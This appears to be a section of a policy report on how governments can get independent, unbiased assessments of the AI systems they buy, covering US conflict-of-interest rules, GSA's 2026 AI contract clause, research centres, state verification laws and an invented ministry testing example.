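Sometimes a government accepts a report with errors that anyone could have found by checking. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte, which also tests AI models for Anthropic, about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalize jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the review in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited nonexistent academic works. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

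The original review did not mention AI. In a corrected version that October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Nothing suggests that a tie to a vendor caused these errors, and careless use of AI is enough to explain them. But the department had hired Deloitte to assess whether an automated system was working properly, and it published the review without noticing that some of the sources were fictitious. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes, while a misleading judgement about the system's design would have been much harder to spot. Rudge could check the review only because it was public, and an integrator's acceptance report usually goes only to the agency.

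### City software and frontier models

Most of the officials in these studies were buying chatbots, permit software or productivity tools, often from small companies. More evidence is available about the most capable general-purpose models. Many outside laboratories test them, their developers publish long reports on them, and the British and American governments have their own testing institutes. A city buying a permit tool from a company with 30 employees has none of this. But the dangers of the leading models include helping to make biological weapons, and far fewer people can test for that than can check whether a chatbot answers parking questions correctly.

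The government's experts on these models also work mainly in the central institutes, while acceptance reports go to the agency installing the system, which may have no more expertise than a city. The agency must judge the whole system, including the documents and instructions the integrator has added, and even a good test of the model by a central institute covers only part of that.

The Pentagon has partly dealt with its shortage of expertise by asking AI developers to assess risks. According to The Intercept, its contracts with them call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers that their own future products might pose. The justification given in the contracts is that the developers are highly skilled at such forecasting and have a clear view of what is coming next. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist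 at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the claim dubious. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the developers, who know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, but it would need its own experts to notice a risk that they had left out.

In classified work, agencies lose the help of outsiders such as Rudge. The Rhombus case shows that military staff can recognise a weak product in a secret programme, but the public may learn of their doubts only through a leak or a lawsuit. We can't infer from the city interviews how often this happens. Intelligence agencies, which have struggled even to count their contract staff, have published nothing comparable about their ability to check contractors' work on AI.

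AI has also improved a great deal since the interviews in the seven cities ended in June 2024. The privacy manager who could not interpret an R-squared value could now get a good explanation from a chatbot, and Deloitte's client could have used one to check whether the references in its report existed. Chatbots should make it easier for officials to catch errors in the documents they receive, but they won't supply the test results that 21 of the 39 vendors left out.

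## Rules and remedies

A government may receive a biased assessment, never hear about a sound one, or have nobody who can judge an assessment's quality. Most remedies help with only one of these problems, so a ministry that picks the wrong remedy can spend a lot without learning much about its AI systems.

### US rules on contractors' conflicts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US government purchasing, requires contracting officers to identify significant conflicts of interest and avoid or reduce them before awarding a contract. Suppose an agency wants a firm to test three chatbots, and the strongest bidder resells one of them. The officer could exclude the bidder, or have it test only the two chatbots it doesn't resell and hire another firm to test the third, though the bidder would still have a reason to mark down its own product's rivals. The officer could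 also accept a firewall, which stops the firm's testers and salespeople from sharing files. Or the agency could decide that it needs this firm anyway and waive the rule in writing.

Firewalls help against unequal access to information but do much less for impaired objectivity, as the case of the Indian rating agencies showed. GAO has long taken this view in its rulings on losing bidders' protests.

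The officer can only deal with ties she knows about, and she learns about most of them from the bidder. The nuclear regulator and the FDA both learned of their contractors' ties from someone other than the contractors. For AI work, a useful disclosure would list, for each developer, the firm's income from it, rights to resell its products, partnerships with it, and any shares it holds in the firm. The firm would have to update the disclosure when something changed, as when Meta bought into Scale AI. Disclosure would cost little, but someone in the agency would have to read it and act on it.

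Excluding firms with ties to a vendor is more effective, but it deprives agencies of more expertise. An agency that refused every firm with a tie to OpenAI would lose Booz Allen, Leidos and Accenture, including some of the people who know OpenAI's models best. It can avoid some of this loss by letting a connected firm install the model and hiring another firm to test it.

The conflict rules also do not automatically apply to "other transactions", which include some of the most important AI contracts, such as the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers. Much of the rules' enforcement comes from protests by losing bidders, and there are none when an agency buys without competition.

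Congress tried to improve the rules in December 2022 with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. The act required the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, to update its definitions and give examples of relationships that can cause conflicts (Schwabe, *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*). The council published its proposal in January 2025. *Preventing the Fox From Guarding the Henhouse* (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proposal would move the conflict rules from Part 9 of the regulation to Part 3 and add standard contract clauses. It also reports that the council had abandoned an earlier attempt, which began in 2011.

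The Trump administration then began rewriting the whole regulation to shorten it. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) lists 20 parts covered by four proposals the FAR Council published in June 2026. The list includes Part 3 but not Part 9, and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process for Contractors’ Proprietary Information* describes Part 3 as covering improper business practices and personal conflicts of interest, which concern individuals more than companies.

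The 2025 proposal seems to have stalled. A letter published by Senator Ernst's office, which cites the Defense Department's July 17, 2026, list of open FAR cases, asked the council for a timeline and an update on any remaining reviews. By then the act was three and a half years old. The new definitions and examples would help an officer see that early access to a developer's product plans can count as a tie, but they would not give her more time to look for ties.

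### Duties along the supply chain

GSA's clause for AI contracts mainly addresses problems that go unreported to the government. GSA wrote three versions in 2026, each with a different rule on who is responsible for a model that the contractor did not make.

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared on March 6. It would have made the contractor answerable for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The contractor would have had to give 30 days' notice before adding such a company or materially changing one. It would also have had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use an old model and its replacement side by side, for 30 days if the new version was a major one. The overlap would have been valuable for safety because the agency could have run the same tests on both models before losing the old one.

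The same draft would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of their suppliers' "discretionary policies". GSA published it a week after Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. GSA dropped that provision from the June draft. The new draft also replaced the single kind of provider with four roles, from developer to service provider, each with its own companion clause. According to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the contractor would need all four to attest that they had met the requirements.

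| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's duty | Answer for every provider's compliance | Choose and oversee the four kinds of firm with due diligence | Make best efforts to vet and oversee subcontractors |
| Firms that must take on duties | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the system | The developer, operator, integrator and service provider | Subcontractors that handle government data |
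| Proof of compliance | Existing documents, on request | Attestations from all four | Flow-downs, subcontractors' attestations and records of vetting |
| Source | GSA | *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, Will |

Companies objected to the June draft for opposite reasons. Palantir, which runs other companies' models for agencies, did not want to be responsible for them. It said holding a platform provider to account for every aspect of such a model's behavior was "irrational" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia objected on behalf of developers that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these developers may never see government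 data and so could not meet the duties.

Both companies have a point, though each was protecting its own business. Palantir cannot control how Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model, but it chooses which models to offer and can test them in its own software. If neither the platform firm nor the developer has a duty to report a fault, the agency may hear about it only from its own users.

The strongest practical objection came from companies that sell to the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) pointed out that most contractors integrate or use models they do not own. The draft clause gave contractors 30 days to say whether a model had been adapted to comply with foreign laws, information that developers typically do not share with customers. The coalition asked for a "safe harbor" that would excuse a contractor if a developer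 refused to cooperate.

The safe harbor would be fair to the contractor, but it would reward developers for refusing to share information. A better version would excuse a contractor only if it promptly told the agency what information it had requested and what the developer had withheld. The agency would then at least know what was missing, and could choose another model.

PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked GSA to phase in the clause and reduce the compliance burden. That burden could also make the market less independent. A large integrator can spread the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over many contracts, while a small testing firm with no ties to a developer may decide against government work.

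The clause is in force, but GSA has not yet put it through formal rulemaking. According to Covington, a law firm, GSA announced the final version on September 28 as a "class deviation", which lets the agency depart from its usual regulation for a group of contracts. GSA can withdraw the clause, or make it permanent after another round of public comment. GSA planned to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of standing contracts with commercial suppliers.

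An attestation mostly shifts the agency's trust to another firm. If an integrator passes on a developer's statement that its model meets the requirements, the agency is relying on the word of the company with the largest stake in the sale. The statement may also contain almost no information, like many of the forms that vendors filled in for US cities.

An attestation still has some value, because it makes one company responsible for a claim. A named engineer could sign one that gives the version tested, the date, the number of failures and the tests left out. Unlike a general promise of compliance, this would make it much easier to prove who knew what, which was the difficulty in the SAIC case, and would let the agency know which tests to repeat.

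If the government ends a contract for cause, the final clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order's value, according to Will. The cap makes the clause more acceptable to small companies, but it also makes concealment a little less risky. The March draft did not require contractors to disclose income from developers, and Wiley Rein's summary of the final clause mentions no such duty. An agency would have to learn about these ties through the separate conflict-of-interest rules.

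The government's right to run its own tests is probably the most useful part of the clause for safety. The March draft let agencies use secret benchmarks on the system as installed and required contractors to supply tools for running them automatically. Secrecy matters because a company that knows the questions can train its model on the answers. But an agency would get little benefit from this right without staff who can write good tests.

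### Assessors without commercial clients

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are one way to get such people without hiring them as civil servants. These centers work for a sponsoring agency under long-term agreements. The FAR bars them from competing with ordinary companies for most federal work and requires them to disclose their business affairs to their sponsor. In return, they can see confidential information, including other companies' data, that an agency would hesitate to show a commercial contractor.

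MITRE, a non-profit that runs several of these centers, also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE has little to gain from favoring a developer, because it does not resell models or compete for installation work. An agency could ask it to test a system or check an integrator's report. That would address both bias and the agency's lack of expertise.

An FFRDC can still have financial reasons to please its sponsor or vendors. Its sponsor provides most of its income and may want good news, as the CIA did about its interrogation programme. MITRE has also charged vendors for public evaluations of their security products. Capacity is limited too, because Congress caps the staff time that the Pentagon can buy from its FFRDCs. An agency that relies on an FFRDC for every judgement may become as dependent on it as it would on a commercial integrator.

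Government institutes can avoid more of these problems by testing models with their own staff. An employee of the British AI Security Institute or the American CAISI has no commercial clients. The government controls the test plan, keeps the raw results and builds knowledge it can use on the next model. The same staff can then judge contractors' work, which an agency cannot do if it has contracted out all its testing.

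Low pay is a problem because testers who hope for better-paid jobs at AI developers have a conflict of interest. A waiting period before they can join a company whose models they tested would reduce that risk, but would also make testing jobs harder to fill. Higher salaries would reduce the risk without making the jobs harder to fill, but would cost more.

Access is less straightforward because CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it needs their goodwill to test unreleased models. Open-weight models are easier because CAISI can download them and test whatever it likes. But according to Will, White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change. Under that policy, even skilled and honest staff would miss faults in open-weight models.

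Officials can also use tests to pressure a company. GSA's final clause allows testing for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean "very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final wording much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but thought it still left officials some room to coerce a vendor. Publishing the test method, even if the questions stay secret, would make such abuse easier to spot.

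Neither kind of assessor can examine every system. A single model may run in dozens of agencies, each with its own documents, instructions and users. The central institutes could test the models and keep a small team to help agencies test the systems integrators have built on them.

### Independent verification organizations

Several US states want private bodies to check AI systems under public supervision. One such body is the independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed group of experts that determines whether an AI system meets set requirements. Four states passed laws on IVOs or similar audits in 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

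Illinois went furthest by requiring developers of the most advanced models, from 2028, to have their catastrophic risks audited every year by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. California will let organizations apply for official status as verifiers if they can show expertise and independence, but it does not require anyone to use them. Connecticut is testing independent verification with up to five organizations, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. Virginia ordered a study. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses.

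A licence does not make a verifier independent if developers can choose which one to hire. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then arranged for Accenture to provide such evaluators. Accenture is also a partner of OpenAI, so the deal gives it a financial interest in two competing developers.

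The paper's proposals would make it harder to hide an omission. Before testing begins, an IVO would write down the question, the version of the system, its intended use and the methods, and it would have to record and justify any later change. A government could then compare the plan with the report and ask why a test was missing. The IVO would have to label any test it added later as exploratory, so that it could not run 50 tests and present the ten best results as if it had planned only those.

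Assessors could also report "insufficient evidence" instead of a pass or fail, which might have suited those who assessed Microsoft's GCC High. They could then decline to approve a system without having to prove that it is unsafe. This only works if agencies treat the finding as a reason to wait, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would gladly accept it.

A government can have the same trouble with its own contractors. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on FAST Enterprises to get data out of its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency could not get complete and credible answers in time. Kalkar and colleagues want laws that require developers to share information with the IVOs that assess systems built on their models. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give some information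 to the companies that build on them.

Each finding would apply only to a particular version, use and setting. A model that answers questions about parking well may do badly on medicines, and an integrator can make it worse at either by giving it the wrong documents. The limit is sensible, but it would make verification expensive, because an agency could not simply reuse another agency's certificate. Kalkar and colleagues would require an outside assessment only where the possible harm is serious and existing checks are not enough.

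They would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess, and bar evaluators from working on a company's models if they or their close relatives own its shares. But the field is small, and evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI risk. An oversight body could check for the resulting bias by slipping systems with known faults into evaluators' ordinary work, a method that Kalkar and colleagues borrow from forensic laboratories.

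Much of this system does not exist. There is no established body to certify evaluators, no fund to pay them and, for many questions, no agreed method of testing. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain from mandatory testing. Their complaint that current laws focus too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday uses fits the kind of evaluation some of them do. But it fairly describes the Illinois law, which would not cover most systems that integrators build for agencies.

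### Testing one model for a ministry

In an invented case, a ministry of agriculture wants an AI model to answer farmers' questions about pesticides. A wrong answer could lead a farmer to poison himself or contaminate a stream. A reseller supplies the model for £3 million a year and keeps 8% (£240,000). Because the reseller knows the product, the ministry offers it £60,000 to test whether the model is safe enough to launch.

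The licence has two years left, so the reseller would lose £480,000 if the ministry cancelled it. If an unfavourable report has an 80% chance of causing that, writing one honestly costs the reseller £384,000 on average. If it would lose £1 million of other work with the ministry after being caught softening the report, softening is profitable whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 38%. The reseller has a stronger conflict of interest than the earlier integrator, which only risked annoying a developer, because its report could end its own sale.

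The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the reseller do the testing. The ministry can still use what the reseller knows by requiring it to hand over customers' complaints, error logs and the developer's warnings about known faults. The tester can check these records, so the ministry does not have to rely on the reseller's opinion of them.

A central office outside the ministry could keep a list of qualified firms and choose the tester by lot. Suppose the list has ten firms. The office excludes four that earn money from the model's developer and one that has nobody who understands pesticides, then draws from the remaining five. If one of those five is known to approve everything, it has a 20% chance of getting the job. That chance might be much higher if the ministry's project team made the choice and had already promised farmers a launch date.

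Kalkar and colleagues prefer rotation or a competition among the qualified firms. A competition is more likely to find the best tester, but it leaves the judges some room for favouritism. Rotation is fairer to the firms, but a developer can see whose turn is next and offer that firm a subcontract. A late draw makes such influence harder, because the developer would have to win over all five firms. But if all ten firms had worked for the developer, any firm drawn would still have a tie to it.

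The central office should also pay the tester, because the project team may want a pass as much as the reseller does. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. This resembles the central fund in the Gujarat trial and would spare taxpayers the cost. But a single ministry would find it far easier to pay £60,000 from the public budget than to set up such a fund.

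Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Instead of rewarding documented faults, the ministry could pay a bonus for accuracy, as Gujarat did, when a second team can reproduce the results.

Repeat testing is easier for AI than for factory smoke. Suppose the tester asks the model 2,000 questions with known answers and reports 20 wrong answers, when the true number was 80. A second team that reruns a random 400 should find about 16 errors where the report shows about four. Having computers ask and mark all 2,000 again costs very little, so the second team may as well do that. It would need the same model version and settings, and should ask each question several times because the model's answers vary.

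Tests that need people are more expensive. The tester might also pay agricultural experts to hold 50 long conversations with the model, at £800 each, and try to draw dangerous advice out of it. If the report leaves out three successful attempts, a second team that repeats ten of the conversations at random has about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three. If the report leaves out only one, the chance is 20%. If the ministry had kept the reseller as its tester, this check could have deterred the reseller from hiding three failures, provided they recurred when the conversations were repeated, but not from hiding one. Requiring recordings of all 50 conversations would be a cheap improvement.

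Rerunning a test plan cannot reveal a danger the plan left out. Perhaps nobody asked what happens when a farmer mixes two products. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a protected fund for retesting that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. The ministry could set aside £7,000 for the second team to try its own ideas. Adding £8,000 for repeating the conversations and £5,000 for administration brings the total to £80,000, or 2.7% of the yearly licence fee.

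That is affordable once, but leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. Repeating everything six times a year would cost £480,000, or 16% of the licence. The ministry could run the automated questions on every version and pay for new conversations only after a major change or a drop in the scores. It would need to learn of the change in time, and a contractual duty to report changes would help.

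Somebody must still decide whether 80 wrong answers in 2,000 are too many. If the ministry waits for the results, a team that wants to launch will be tempted to call 4% acceptable. The ministry could set the limit before testing, with a stricter one for answers that could poison someone, and publish both. It should also finish the tests before farmers begin to rely on the model, because FedRAMP's experience with Microsoft suggests that a good report may arrive too late to matter.
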